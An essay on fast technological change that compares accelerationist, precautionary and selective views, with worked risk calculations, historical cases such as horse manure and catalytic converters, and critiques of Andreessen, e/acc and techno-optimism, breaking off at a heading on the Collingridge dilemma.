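# Fast technological change: general optimism or heed to specific dangers?

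## The dispute and the three main stances

People in philosophy, economics and public policy have long disagreed about how fast a society should develop new technology and whether it should develop everything it can. Most people in the dispute take one of three stances. Accelerationism is the view that people should speed up all technological progress, because its benefits exceed its harms and delay is itself harmful. The precautionary stance is that a plausible threat of serious harm justifies restricting a technology before anyone has proved the harm. The selective stance is that progress should be fast in general, with exceptions for particular technologies when someone can name a danger and make a case that it is real. The dispute covers medicines, energy, weapons and much else, and the 2026 argument over whether to slow the development of artificial intelligence (AI) is one instance.

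### One decision, three answers

Suppose a government must decide whether to release a new biological technique. The technique has a 90% chance of curing diseases that now kill a million people a year. It also has a one-in-a-thousand chance of containing a hidden fault that would start an epidemic and kill 100 million. Five years of testing would reveal any such fault, but nobody would get the cures in the meantime.

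An accelerationist would release the technique now. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen (2023) defines accelerationism as "the conscious and deliberate propulsion of technological development". (The name also refers to an older family of political theories that seek radical social change by intensifying capitalism.) He holds that more technology can solve any material problem, including problems that technology created, so even an epidemic would be a problem for later inventors to solve. He also writes that any slowing of AI will cause deaths, and that letting people die whom AI would have saved is a form of murder. An accelerationist would make the same charge against the five years of testing.

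A precautionary thinker runs the tests even while agreeing that the epidemic will almost certainly never happen. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007), the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson distinguishes pessimism from cautiousness. Pessimists believe that bad outcomes are more probable than the best estimate suggests, whereas cautious people may hold accurate beliefs and still act to keep the worst outcomes unlikely. His example of an aircraft engine shows why someone might act without proof. Mechanics suspect a serious defect but cannot confirm it. Grounding a sound aircraft would delay the passengers by some hours, but letting a faulty one fly could kill them. Scientists have good reason to demand strong evidence before they accept that an effect exists, but the mechanics don't need that much evidence to ground the aircraft. The precautionary principle and its rival, the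 proactionary principle, are attempts to turn such attitudes towards risk into rules for regulators.

Someone who takes the selective stance first asks what the one-in-a-thousand figure is based on. A virologist might be able to identify the step that could go wrong, explain how the resulting virus would spread and estimate how many people it would kill. This would be specific foresight, meaning a warning that specifies the technology, how it would do harm and how great the harm would be. Given such a warning, someone with the selective stance waits for the tests. If the critics can offer only a feeling that people should not tamper with nature, they release the technique at once.

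Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue against building AI far more capable than humans, but they support technology in general. In *Are you anti-technology?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, they champion nuclear energy, cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them) and human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a treatment. They even applaud the industrialisation of London, although the coal smoke gave many bystanders lung cancer. They make an exception for superintelligent AI because of the scope of the harm it could cause.

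The selective stance responds to particular dangers rather than seeking a midpoint between the other two. In *Raised in Technophilia*, Yudkowsky (2008) recalls growing up with a strong distrust of anyone who remarked that technology has risks as well as benefits, since such people had so often opposed things like vaccination and anaesthetics in childbirth. He still thought that distrust had a sound historical basis, and he had no patience for people who seek a middle way for its own sake. A particular argument about nanotechnology, the building of machines molecule by molecule, changed his mind in 1997 or 1998. Its enthusiasts said that defending against hostile nanomachines would be easy, but he noticed that attackers had held the advantage over defenders since 1945 and that nobody could yet secure an ordinary computer network. He first concluded that researchers should push ahead with AI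 at full speed so that it would arrive before nanotechnology. By 2008 he regarded that as an error, and AI later became the main exception to his optimism about technology. Someone who takes the selective stance can therefore still pick the wrong dangers to focus on.

### Weighing a small chance of disaster

The usual way to compare the options is by expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Releasing the technique now saves, on average, 0.9 × 1 million = 900,000 lives a year, or 4.5 million over the five years that testing would take. The possible epidemic adds 0.001 × 100 million = 100,000 expected deaths. On these figures, the expected benefit of releasing now is 45 times the expected harm, which supports the accelerationist.

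The 4.5 million lives are the opportunity cost of testing, meaning the benefit lost by not choosing the best alternative. Such losses are easy to overlook because nobody can identify the people who would have lived. Yudkowsky cites an estimate that the US Food and Drug Administration's long approval process prevents 5,000 casualties a year by keeping harmful drugs off the market and causes between 20,000 and 120,000 by delaying good ones. A commenter objected that the estimate omits everyone the process protects by discouraging sellers of worthless remedies from applying. The objection is fair and leaves the size of the net effect in doubt, but the deaths from delay still have to be counted.

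If the epidemic would instead kill all of the roughly eight billion people alive, and the other numbers stay the same, the expected deaths rise to 0.001 × 8 billion = 8 million. That is more than the 4.5 million lives lost because of testing, so by the same method the government should wait, even though this calculation gives no weight to people not yet born. The danger is now an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. A catastrophe that left survivors in a permanently miserable condition would also count.

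A harm is irreversible when no later action can realistically undo it. All deaths are irreversible, including those of patients who die waiting for the tests, so irreversibility alone does not favour caution. But the government can reverse a decision to test by abandoning the tests and releasing the technique at any time, whereas it cannot recall a virus that is already spreading. Extinction would also leave nobody to learn from the mistake, as the survivors of a lesser disaster could.

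Some critics don't accept that expected value alone should decide between risks. Hansson compares a 1 in 1,000 chance that one person dies with a 1 in 100,000 chance that fifty people die. The expected deaths are 0.001 and 0.0005, so someone who counts every death equally and maximises expected value has to choose the second risk. Many people would rather avoid the larger accident, but the method rules out that preference. It can also seem unfair, because it requires giving one person a 90 per cent chance of death rather than giving each of a hundred people a 1 per cent chance, as the expected deaths are 0.9 and 1.

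The probabilities can also be hard to estimate. Engineers know how often a familiar component fails because they have long records of its use, but for a new type of component they have only expert estimates, which need constant revision. The "one in a thousand" in the government's decision would be an estimate of this kind. If the true figure were one in a hundred, the expected deaths from the original epidemic would be a million. If it were one in ten, they would be 10 million, and the government should test even though the epidemic would leave most people alive. Much of the dispute between the stances is therefore about what to do when nobody can defend a particular probability.

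Expected value also ignores who bears the risk. A patient who volunteers for an experimental treatment risks her own life, but a government that releases the technique risks the lives of people who never agreed to it, some of whom have none of the diseases in question. If Anyone Builds It orders such cases by whose lives are at risk, from one's own to those of customers, bystanders and finally the whole human species. Yudkowsky and Soares would let informed, voluntary customers decide for themselves, however mad the invention, but they think each step beyond that needs a stronger justification.

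It is hard to settle how strong a right people have not to be put at risk by others. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hansson proposes that everyone has a prima facie right (one that holds unless something outweighs it) not to be exposed to risk by others. An absolute right would make social life impossible, because every driver slightly endangers everybody else in town. Requiring each person's actual consent would also fail, since any resident could then forbid all the others to drive. Hansson's partial solution is reciprocity. I may endanger you a little by driving because you may do the same to me, and we both gain from living among cars. The biological technique might pass this test if the cures reached everyone who ran the risk, but it would plainly fail if one country kept the cures while the whole world faced the epidemic.

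### Four questions that people run together

People who call themselves optimists or pessimists about technology are often answering different questions. One is whether technology as a whole has been good for people so far. Another is whether getting the same inventions sooner would be better. A third is whether people should build a particular technology at all. A fourth is who decides, which could be inventors, buyers and sellers in a market, voters, or the people who would bear the risk.

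Answering one of these questions does not settle the others. Somebody may be grateful for electricity and vaccines and still think that society adapts badly when changes come too quickly. Another person may want faster progress nearly everywhere but oppose one particular weapon. Two people who agree that the government should release the biological technique may disagree about whether the government had the right to decide.

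The economist Noah Smith's *Thoughts on techno-optimism*, published in Noahpinion shortly after Andreessen's manifesto, separates the belief that much useful technology remains to be discovered from the belief that new technology will make the world better. Smith expects autonomous drones to advance hugely within a decade, for example, but he expects armies to be the main users and is not confident that human welfare will improve as a result. He also separates unconditional optimists, who think things will go well whatever people do, from conditional optimists like himself, who think things will go well only if people choose the right policies. He points out that factory work became tolerable and cars became safe after years of labour regulation and consumer protection. A conditional optimist can read the historical record as evidence for both technology and regulation, which makes it hard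 to use as evidence for either alone.

Andreessen trusts markets and people with local knowledge to decide, and regards central planning as doomed. In his Noahpinion essay, Smith leaves the choice to society as a whole. Inventors give society more options, and society then chooses among them. Smith thinks a scientist who refuses to build something has lost faith in other people's ability to choose well. This account suits inventions like the printing press, where societies had a long time to learn from early misuse. It suits the biological technique less well, because if the fault is there, the only choice that matters is whether to release the technique.

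### Von Neumann's essay of 1955

The dispute goes back at least to June 1955, when the business magazine Fortune published *Can We Survive Technology?*, an essay by the mathematician John von Neumann, then a member of the US Atomic Energy Commission. It was part of a series called "The Fabulous Future: America in 1980", whose other contributors included Adlai Stevenson and Chief Justice Earl Warren. The Free Press has noted that von Neumann's essay stood out from the cheerful essays around it.

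Von Neumann thought technologies were "always constructive and beneficial, directly or indirectly", but he saw a danger in the world running out of room for them. Since the eighteenth century, industry had brought cheaper energy, easier control and faster communication. People's reaction times and habits had stayed much the same, so they used the extra speed mostly to run larger operations over ever wider areas in the same time as before. The world could absorb the resulting tensions while there was new territory to spread into and states could merge into larger ones. By 1955 the operations were approaching the size of the earth and had nowhere further to spread. The problem was clearest in war, in which, he wrote, existing nations would soon be as unstable as a country the size of Manhattan would have been against the weapons of 1900.

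He expected similar dangers from inventions that nobody thought of as weapons. He believed that within a few decades people would be able to alter the climate deliberately, for instance by spreading thin layers of coloured matter on ice fields to make them absorb more sunlight and melt. The knowledge needed for the most helpful scheme of this sort would also serve for climatic warfare. He concluded from such cases that the danger is intrinsic to technological power, and that the more useful a technique could be, the more it can destabilise.

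That conclusion made him reject bans on particular technologies, which he called a "pseudosolution". The branches of science and technology are so entangled, he argued, that in the long run holding one back would require ending all technological progress. Useful and harmful techniques also lie too close together for anyone to separate them. Governments had tried hard to keep military science separate from open science, but their successes lasted perhaps five years. A ban would have to last much longer and cover the whole world, because any country that broke it might gain a military advantage. But an authority able to enforce such a ban could exist only if the nations had already resolved their conflicts. Most important, he thought, prohibiting invention went against the whole ethos of the industrial age, and he could imagine people accepting it only after the disasters they feared had happened.

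These arguments are stronger against permanent bans on whole fields than against short delays. Von Neumann acknowledged in passing that gaining even a few years may be important for military secrets, and a government that wants five years to test one technique is asking for about that much time.

He would have preferred an end to war as an instrument of national policy, but he doubted that it would come, since the revulsion after the First World War had not survived a serious political crisis twenty years later. The alternative was "a long sequence of small, correct decisions", made day by day or year by year. He thought new political forms would also be necessary, but he declined to design them because he believed most first guesses about the social effects of technology turn out wrong. "For progress there is no cure," he wrote, and the only qualities he could specify for living with it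 were patience, flexibility and intelligence. His most hopeful thought was that the human species had come through similar tests before, "after varying amounts of trouble".

The advice is hard to reconcile with his own account of the danger. Making decisions one at a time works when people can notice a bad one and correct it, but he had warned a few pages earlier that even minor inventions in nuclear weaponry might be decisive before anyone could devise a countermeasure.

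## The case for optimism from technology's record

People who favour fast technological progress in general usually argue that technology has greatly improved human life and that whatever caused the improvement is still at work. They conclude that people should presume a new technology will be good. Evidence about a particular invention can override this presumption, but the stronger the two premises are, the more evidence that should take.

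### What has improved, and why

Worldwide life expectancy rose from 51.2 years in 1950 to 76.3 in 2023 for women, and from 47.9 to 71.5 for men, according to *Global age-sex-specific all-cause mortality and life expectancy estimates for 204 countries* (2025), by the GBD 2023 Demographics Collaborators. It fell by about two years during the COVID-19 pandemic and then recovered, although the World Health Organization estimates in *World Health Statistics 2026* that it is still slightly below its 2019 level.

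About 4.9 million children died before their fifth birthday in 2024, less than half as many as in 2000, according to WHO's *Progress in reducing child deaths slows as 4.9 million children die* (2026). Extreme poverty has fallen even faster. The World Bank's *Poverty* estimates that 2.3 billion people, more than two in five, lived on less than $3 a day in 1990. In 2026 the number is 811 million, or about one in ten.

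Technology's contribution to this progress is harder to determine. The World Bank credits the fall in poverty largely to economic growth in East and South Asia. Such growth depends on technology, but much of the technology already existed elsewhere, and more people became able to use it.

The evidence is better for child mortality, because researchers can compare countries with the same income at different dates. Peru's child mortality rate in 1900 was 371 per 1,000, three times that of a country with about the same real income in 2016, according to the Center for Global Development, a think tank. The highest recorded national rate fell from 537 in 1900, in Chile, to 127 in 2016, in Chad. Something other than income must have reduced child deaths in poor countries, and the think tank cites work by the economist Charles Kenny suggesting that knowledge and technology mattered perhaps as much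 as income.

*Why has under-5 mortality decreased at such different rates in different countries?* gives technology a larger share. It covers 95 developing countries from 1970 to 2000 and finds that child mortality fell by about 2.7% a year even after controlling for socioeconomic and geographic factors, which compounds to a fall of 56% over thirty years. On the usual method, a doubling of income goes with a fall in child mortality of about 22%. When the paper lets the yearly rate of decline differ between countries, that figure drops to about 8%. It attributes around 80% of the recent decline to "technical progress".

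That label covers whatever part of the decline the other measured factors don't explain, so it can include better-run clinics as well as new vaccines. Sri Lanka shows how hard it is to separate new techniques from better administration. *Infant and Child Mortality in Developing Countries* reports that, on the best estimate, an anti-malaria programme produced close to half of the fall in mortality there between 1930 and 1960. The programme needed both effective techniques and a government able to carry them out across the country.

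### Whether the causes still operate

The second premise looks weaker in 2026 than it did a decade ago. *The World Is Developing at Its Slowest Pace in 75 Years*, by Mahler, Serajuddin and colleagues, bases the claim in its title on six indicators that go back to 1950. The decline in child mortality has slowed by more than 60% since 2015. The World Bank's *Extreme Poverty* projects that the share of people in extreme poverty will rise from around 10% to around 15% by 2050 if countries continue on their current paths. Progress isn't automatic in rich countries either. In high-income North America, the death rate among people aged 30 to 39 rose by 49.9% between 2011 and 2023.

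An optimist can fairly reply that none of this shows technology has stopped working. The World Bank blames the slowdown in poverty reduction on debt, conflict, the pandemic, extreme weather and slow economic growth, and WHO says that proven, low-cost interventions could prevent most of the remaining child deaths. If so, the record is a better argument for spreading existing technology than for inventing more of it faster. The two aims overlap, though, because some inventions, such as a vaccine that needs no refrigeration, make technology easier to spread.

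### Danaher's four premises

The philosopher John Danaher, in *Techno-Optimism*, sets out what an optimist would have to prove. He defines techno-optimism as the view that technology plays a key role in ensuring that good prevails over bad. Improvement alone is not enough for him. If life were mostly miserable and everybody received one extra ice cream a week, life would be better, but nobody would have a reason for optimism. An argument for techno-optimism therefore needs four premises:

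- The facts premise describes how things are or will be.
- The values premise gives the standards for judging those facts.
- The evaluation premise is that, by those standards, good probably prevails over bad.
- The technology premise is that technology probably plays a key role in bringing this about.

Figures on life expectancy support only part of the first premise, because critics can accept them and still dispute the values, for instance by preferring a simple life to a rich one. Optimists usually answer by naming so many values that the critic is bound to share some, which Danaher calls "pluralistic overwhelm". In *Enlightenment Now* (2018) the psychologist Steven Pinker does this with longevity, democracy, equal rights, pollution and many other measures. Another objection is that people get used to whatever they have and become dissatisfied again. Danaher grants that this may be true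 of happiness, but points out that it does not apply to everything. Someone who lives to 150 is better off than someone who dies at 70, even if long lives have become normal.

Danaher thinks the most serious problem for optimists is that they don't know the future. Michael Keary, a critic of climate modelling, found that modellers often assume technology will improve smoothly, whereas in the past it has improved in bursts, some of them lucky. Danaher thinks this objection is in a sense unanswerable, and he gives up the strong form of techno-optimism, which holds that good is certain to prevail by a wide margin and that technology is enough to ensure it. He adds that pessimists know no more about the future than optimists do.

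He defends a modest version with four claims. First, it is possible that technology will help good to prevail. Second, whether it does depends partly on what people do together, including the institutions they build to choose among ideas. Third, believing that they can succeed makes success more likely, because it leads them to act. Fourth, people should therefore hold this belief and act on it. For the third claim he relies on psychological studies, including some of patients with HIV and breast cancer, in which people who believed they could influence their situation tended to do better. But a patient's recovery is very different from the conduct of a whole civilisation, and confidence can also make people careless. The modest version also includes no advice about speed, so a regulator who delays a drug to test it could accept all four claims.

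### Andreessen's manifesto

In his 2023 manifesto, Andreessen argues that growth can come only from more people, more natural resources or better technology. He says populations in developed countries are shrinking and natural resources are limited, which leaves technology as the only permanent source of growth, and he believes that everything good follows from growth. As evidence, he lists problems that technology has solved, citing the Green Revolution in farming for starvation, electric light for darkness and vaccines for pandemics. He wants everyone to use as much energy as people in rich countries do, and then a thousand times as much, and he thinks the population could easily pass 50 billion.

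The list contains only successes, so it cannot show how often technology succeeds. Andreessen's best evidence is a finding by the economist William Nordhaus that innovators keep about 2% of the economic value of their inventions, while the rest goes to society. This is a good answer to the claim that technology mainly enriches its makers. But it describes only how people share the gains, and a technology could spread its gains widely and still do more harm than good to people who neither make nor buy it.

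Andreessen also lists ideas he considers enemies, including "existential risk", "sustainability" and "tech ethics", and calls them parts of a campaign against technology and life. He offers almost no reply to the specific dangers discussed under those headings. His own position also has some tension in it. He writes that markets and technology form a machine that spirals upward forever, the kind of determinism Danaher rejects. Near the end, though, he quotes the physicist David Deutsch, who says that the future is open and that everyone is responsible for it. If Deutsch is right, the upward spiral could stop or turn downward, and people have a reason to look out for what might cause that.

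### Effective accelerationism and thermodynamics

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is an online movement that a pseudonymous Twitter user called Beff Jezos announced in May 2022, according to *Tech Strikes Back* in The New Atlantis. Its supporters share Andreessen's trust in markets, but some also claim that their views are based on physics. *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* sets out the argument.

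The argument for effective accelerationism (e/acc) begins with the physicist Jeremy England's work on dissipative adaptation, the idea that matter in a flow of energy tends to rearrange itself to capture and use up more of that energy. This increases entropy, roughly the disorder of a system. The e/acc writers infer that the universe favours futures in which matter captures more energy. On their account, life arose because organisms do this well, and intelligence arose because it helps organisms find resources. Companies and states compete in the same way on a larger scale, so the writers regard capitalism as a form of intelligence. They conclude that people should follow the "will of the universe" and speed up this process.

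They oppose central control because of a theorem by the biologist Ronald Fisher that the average fitness of a population rises faster when its members vary more in fitness. Suppose half of an economy grows at 1% a year and half at 5%. The average begins at 3% and climbs, because the faster half becomes a larger part of the whole. If everything grew at 3%, the average would stay at 3%. They argue that regulation makes firms more alike and so slows this improvement. But fitness in the theorem means only success at spreading, and what spreads can be harmful, as antibiotic-resistant bacteria are.

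The main objection is that a physical tendency does not show what ought to happen. A reader of the notes imagined a doctor who refuses to treat a woman's cancer because it is the will of the universe that her body should return its nutrients to the soil. Even a perfect description of the nitrogen cycle would give the doctor no reason to let her die. Some supporters answer that resisting the universe is pointless because anyone who tries will lose. But if the outcome were certain, no movement would be needed to bring it about. Thermodynamics also reveals little about speed, which is what accelerationists care about. Chemists can use it to work out which reactions can happen, but not how fast they will go or whether they will release energy quickly enough to explode.

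One contributor to *What's the deal with Effective Accelerationism (e/acc)?*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, suggests how the mistake might arise. People notice that things they value, such as health and knowledge, have grown along with energy use. They start to use energy as a measure of progress, then forget that it was only a measure and pursue it for its own sake. The notes go some way in this direction, since they profess no particular allegiance to biological life and some of their writers expect intelligence to move to other material. A defender of the movement, writing in *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists*, says that Jezos does not expect AI to kill everyone, because a world with less consciousness would have less value. Consciousness may be a good thing to value, but that value doesn't come from thermodynamics. The same defender thinks the real disagreement is over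 whether markets keep technology in line with human aims. That is a question of economics and history, and people can look for evidence on it.

### Which past cases to count

An estimate from past cases depends on the reference class, the set of cases counted. Optimists usually count all technology. Some critics call this a bucket error, which means treating different things as one because they share a name. Ploughs, hair clips, glucose monitors and computer viruses are all technology, but we can learn little about viruses from the history of ploughs. Optimists also tend to leave out nuclear and chemical weapons, though these are technology too. Governments have restricted both, and it is hard to argue that the world has lost much as a result.

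Defenders of the broad class reply that more cases make a better estimate. Anyone can choose a narrow class with a terrible record, such as self-replicating biological weapons, but it will contain few examples, and nobody can be sure that an invention belongs in it before the invention exists. This is a sound reason to use the broad class when people know only that a technology is new, but it is less persuasive once they know how the technology works. An engineer could calculate a precise failure rate from the record of every structure ever built, but that rate would be a poor guide to whether a particular suspension bridge will fall down.

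A milder defence is that "technology is good" is a rule of thumb, like "lying is wrong", that people should set aside only on strong evidence. I find this the most reasonable form of the argument, but even a reliable rule of thumb is little help in judging the risk of rare disasters. Suppose that a thousand major technologies have appeared and none has destroyed civilisation. If each had carried an independent 0.3% chance of doing so, the chance of surviving them all would be 0.997 to the power of 1,000, or about 5%. The average risk was therefore probably lower than 0.3%. But if it had been 0.03%, the chance of survival would be about 74%, so the record is almost no evidence against that figure. With eight billion people alive, a 0.03% chance of killing everyone amounts to 2.4 million expected deaths for each new technology.

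Even this calculation may make technology look safer than it is, because people can only look back from a world where humanity survived. If one of the thousand technologies had killed everyone, nobody would be left to count it, so historians will always find a record without human extinction, whether the risk was 0.03% or 30%.

One reply is that this bias hides only the disasters that leave no observers. Most dangers that could kill everyone would more often kill only some people, and the survivors would record it. The rise in life expectancy is real, and so is the absence of any technological accident that killed a tenth of humanity. This record is reassuring about dangers that vary in scale, as epidemics do, but much less so about a technology that either works or kills everybody. A second reply is that a safe world was more likely than a dangerous one to still have people in it, so our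 existence is some evidence that the risks were low. Philosophers disagree about whether anyone may use their own existence as evidence this way.

### Whether greater power changes the argument

The AI researcher Richard Ngo thinks techno-optimism was the right outlook for almost all of human history, and that people still underrate what technology and individual liberty have achieved. But he thinks technology has become so powerful that the old argument for optimism no longer applies.

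Ngo points to three problems that have grown with technology. The first is war, which became more destructive with machine guns, then the bombing of whole cities, then nuclear weapons. The world avoided nuclear war partly through luck and the judgement of individuals such as Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 decided that a warning of incoming American missiles was false. The second is exploitation. Ngo's main example is factory farming, which in his estimate kills about as many animals each year as the number of humans who have ever lived. Anyone who gives animals much moral weight may have to reject Danaher's evaluation premise for the present day, whatever has happened to human life expectancy. The third is that a few reckless or malicious people can do more damage than before, for example by engineering a virus.

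Ngo does not think these problems would be enough to defeat techno-optimism. Wars have become rarer as well as larger, and cheap substitutes for meat may end factory farming. He changes his mind because of AI. Until now, human beings have chosen the aims and used technology to pursue them, so more power has usually meant more of what people wanted. AI systems that make many decisions on their own might pursue other aims, and people who lost control of them would not get a second chance. He expects a good outcome to be more likely than a bad one, but he sees little gain in hurrying because he thinks there is plenty of time left in the universe.

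Ngo calls his alternative techno-humanism, a term borrowed from the historian Yuval Noah Harari. It would combine building new technology with a scientific effort to understand what people value and how technology can serve those values. Examples include better voting systems and research into the motives of AI systems. Some optimists reply that their movement has always had humanist aims. The reply has some merit, but aims alone do not provide the understanding that Ngo thinks is missing. In effect, he is optimistic about technology but makes an exception for AI. How well justified that exception is depends on his forecast about AI, which the record of earlier inventions can do little to confirm or refute.

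### Who sets the pace

Another objection is that few people have any say in what gets invented, although optimists say that "we" invent our way out of problems. The twenty companies that spent the most on research and development in 2016 had their headquarters in seven countries, with eleven of the companies in the United States. Most of the world's population lives with what such companies and their governments decide to build. Some of those people are worse off as a result, and a rising average can hide their losses.

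Andreessen's answer is that a sale happens only when both sides expect to benefit. This leaves out people who aren't part of the sale, such as the factory's neighbours and the worker whose job disappears. A better answer is that the poor have gained enormously from inventions they had no part in choosing, as the fall in child mortality shows. Even so, the people affected by a technology often find faults that its makers missed. Some faults take a long time to appear. Asbestos workers, for example, developed lung cancer about twenty years after exposure. When new products arrive faster than anyone can study them, more of these faults go unnoticed until they have harmed many people. Past progress depended in part on people noticing and correcting such mistakes, so faster change could weaken one of the causes of progress that optimists are counting on.

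## Whether later technology repairs the harms of earlier technology

Optimists answer the worry that fast change leaves people too little time to notice mistakes by arguing that later technology removes the harms of earlier technology. If a harm lasts only until someone invents a repair, faster invention shortens it, and regulators who slow technology prolong the damage from machines already in use.

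This repair argument differs from the claim that technology will eventually cure ills it did not cause, such as ageing. Faster invention brings a cure for ageing closer without adding to the problem, but it can create new technological harms as well as speed up the repair of existing ones.

### Simon, Deutsch and Wildavsky

In *Resources and Population*, the economist Julian Simon (1996) argues that shortages of natural resources lead to discoveries that leave people better off than if the shortages had never happened. Growing populations and incomes raise the demand for a resource such as copper, and its rising price prompts people to search for new sources and substitutes. Most of them fail, but a few succeed. As evidence, Simon points to two centuries of falling real prices for food and raw materials. He also won a bet on metal prices against the biologist Paul Ehrlich. In a passage from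 his 1981 book quoted by Pooley and Tupy (2018), he allows for "an adjustment period" before relief comes. According to MasterResource, a blog on energy policy, he also thought that progress required political and economic freedom.

Simon's mechanism depends on prices. A copper shortage raises the price of copper, so buyers pay people to end it. Factory smoke doesn't have this effect, because the owner pays nothing to emit it and the neighbours who breathe it have no market in which to buy cleaner air, so nobody starts looking for a remedy unless a government or a lawsuit gives them a reason to.

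The physicist David Deutsch argues more broadly in *What Are You Optimistic About?* (2007) that solutions are always possible, because the laws of physics set no limit on human improvement. On this view, a problem remains unsolved only because people have not yet found the solution.

A solution can be possible and still come too late, or go unused after people find it. In an interview with Joe Walker, in *Against Bayesianism*, Deutsch imagines somebody in 1900 who learns by magic that nuclear energy is coming. That person could sensibly have predicted that carbon dioxide would not build up in the atmosphere, since people would need far less fossil fuel by the middle of the century. The prediction would have been wrong because an environmental movement stigmatised nuclear power, which nobody in 1900 could have foreseen. Deutsch uses the story to show that the future is unpredictable, but it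 also shows that an invention can exist for decades without repairing the harm it could repair.

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky was more interested in how people find out what needs repair. In *Searching for Safety* (1988), he defends trial and error against trial without error, a policy of keeping a technology out of use until its makers have solved the problems it might create. He argues that people learn from small accidents about dangers nobody predicted, and that they get better at recovering from accidents with practice. A society that allows no errors also keeps its old dangers. Contemporary Thinkers, a website on political thought, summarises one of his examples: if a government bans a slightly toxic chemical with a long record of use, firms may replace it with one that people know much less about. In *Trial Without Error* (1979), a letter to American Scientist written days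 after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, Wildavsky denied that the accident had refuted him. But he agreed that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm in advance, which is a big exception because people have to survive an error to learn from it.

### From horses to catalytic converters

The favourite example of a chain of repairs begins with horses. New York and Brooklyn had between 150,000 and 175,000 of them in 1880, according to Access Magazine, and they dropped three to four million pounds of manure a day. Flies bred in the manure and spread typhoid and infant diarrhoea. For a long time the manure had helped to pay for its own removal. In 1803 New York spent about $26,000 on street cleaning and earned over $29,000 by selling the manure to farmers and others, according to American Heritage's *Urban Pollution*. As the number of horses rose the market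 collapsed, and by the end of the century stable owners had to pay people to take the stuff away. (A much-repeated forecast, supposedly from The Times in 1894, that manure would bury London's streets nine feet deep is probably a legend. Nobody has found the article, and The Times disowned it in 2018.)

Cars outnumbered horses in New York traffic counts for the first time in 1912, and many people welcomed them as a cure for pollution. Scientific American described the motor vehicle as "always noiseless or nearly so". Cars did improve on horses in some ways. Horse-drawn vehicles in Chicago killed nearly seven times as many people per vehicle in 1916 as cars did there in 1997. But few early supporters of the car foresaw smog, and cars made travel so attractive that people travelled far more. According to Access Magazine, a modern car is much less harmful per mile than a horse, but all cars together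 may do more harm than all the horses did.

In 1970 Congress required car makers to cut emissions from new cars by 90% within five years, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency's chronology *Milestones*. The limit on nitrogen oxides seemed nearly impossible to meet, but Legal Planet's *Cars, Smog, and EPA* credits it with forcing car companies to make the necessary breakthroughs in catalytic converters. New cars first met an amended version of the standards in 1981, and by then most had three-way catalysts with on-board computers, according to an EPA timeline. For most tailpipe pollutants, new passenger vehicles are now 98 to 99% cleaner than those of the 1960s, according to the EPA.

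The reduction in car pollution is a real success, and it came while Americans were driving more and more. But sixty-nine years passed between when cars overtook horses in New York and when cars that met the emissions standards arrived. The repair depended heavily on the law. A driver who bought a cleaner car in 1965 would have paid the whole cost and received almost none of the benefit, since the air over a city depends on everyone else's exhaust.

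Cars did less to rid cities of horse manure than people often suppose. Nautilus' *Did Cars Save Our Cities From Horses?* (2013) argues that the usual story is too simple. Electric streetcars took over much of the horses' work while cars were still rare, and manure was a small part of a waste problem that included factory refuse and human sewage. Sewers, street cleaners and sanitation laws did much of the cleaning. An optimist could fairly reply that sewers and streetcars are technology too, but people had to vote for the sewers and pay for them, so the episode doesn't show that inventors will repair such harms if left alone.

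### When speed reduces the total harm

Suppose a technology does 1 unit of harm a year until a fix arrives in year 30, for a total of 30 units. If faster progress brings the fix in year 15, the total falls to 15. But faster progress can also mean that people adopt the harmful technology more quickly and on a larger scale. If that doubles the yearly harm, the total is 2 × 15 = 30 units again. In that case, the earlier fix doesn't reduce the total harm, though people may still prefer faster progress because they get the technology's benefits sooner.

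Total harm also depends on whether the fixes have side effects, as the car did. Suppose the first problem does 1 unit of harm a year and each fix takes 30 years. If each fix creates a new problem half as harmful as the last, the harm adds up to 30 + 15 + 7.5 and so on, which never exceeds 60. If every new problem is as harmful as the last, people suffer 1 unit a year forever, however quickly each problem is fixed.

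All this assumes that a working fix arrives. That happens only if people notice the harm, it can be undone, somebody pays to undo it, and the society responsible for the repair survives until then. Smog met all four conditions. People could see it and feel it in their eyes, the air cleared when emissions fell, car buyers paid for the catalytic converters, and the cities survived.

### Carbon dioxide

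A catalytic converter works partly by turning carbon monoxide and unburnt fuel into carbon dioxide and water. It therefore does not reduce the car's contribution to global warming, which is much harder to repair.

People have at least noticed global warming. Even Simon, who had little patience for predictions of doom, wrote that people who warn of real problems are helpful. But much of the carbon dioxide people emit stays in the air for centuries. In the early 2000s, campaigners and scientists argued about whether to aim for a concentration of 350, 450 or 550 parts per million. According to a lecture in Gresham College's *What will it take to stop global warming*, they could not settle the question, and by the end of the decade scientists were asking how to stop emitting the gas altogether.

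Doubling emissions while halving the wait for a fix leaves the total harm unchanged if the harm ends with the emissions, but increases it if the harm persists. Suppose that each year's emissions do 1 unit of harm in every year from then on, and that a fix in year 30 stops new emissions but removes nothing from the air. The annual harm rises from 1 unit in the first year to 30 in the thirtieth, for a total of 465. Now suppose that faster progress doubles emissions and brings the fix forward to year 15. The harm reaches 30 units a year in half the time and stays there, so the total by year 30 is 690. Halving the wait without raising emissions would reduce the total to 345, so the accelerationist's case depends on whether clean technology speeds up more than dirty technology does.

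To undo the harm from carbon dioxide emissions, people would have to remove the gas from the air. Doing this with machines has so far cost several hundred dollars or more per tonne, and people emit about 40 billion tonnes a year. At $500 a tonne, removing a single year's emissions would cost $20 trillion, roughly a sixth of the world's annual economic output. At $100 a tonne, which developers have long aimed for, it would cost $4 trillion. That would only keep up with new emissions and would leave the gas from earlier decades in the air. The price may well fall a long way, as the price of solar panels did, but someone would still have to pay. A country that removes a tonne of carbon dioxide shares the benefit with the whole world, so each country would prefer the others to do it.

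In *Climate Change and the Joys of Punishment*, Lea-Henry draws on Deutsch to argue that limiting emissions by limiting economic activity is dangerous because it avoids the problem instead of solving it. The argument has some merit, since a poorer world would have less money for sea walls, research and carbon removal. But avoiding emissions also avoids the cost of removing them later, which is a good reason to prefer avoidance when a harm accumulates. Avoiding and solving are also less distinct than Lea-Henry suggests, since an electricity company that replaces a coal plant with a nuclear one does both.

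### The Collingridge dilemma

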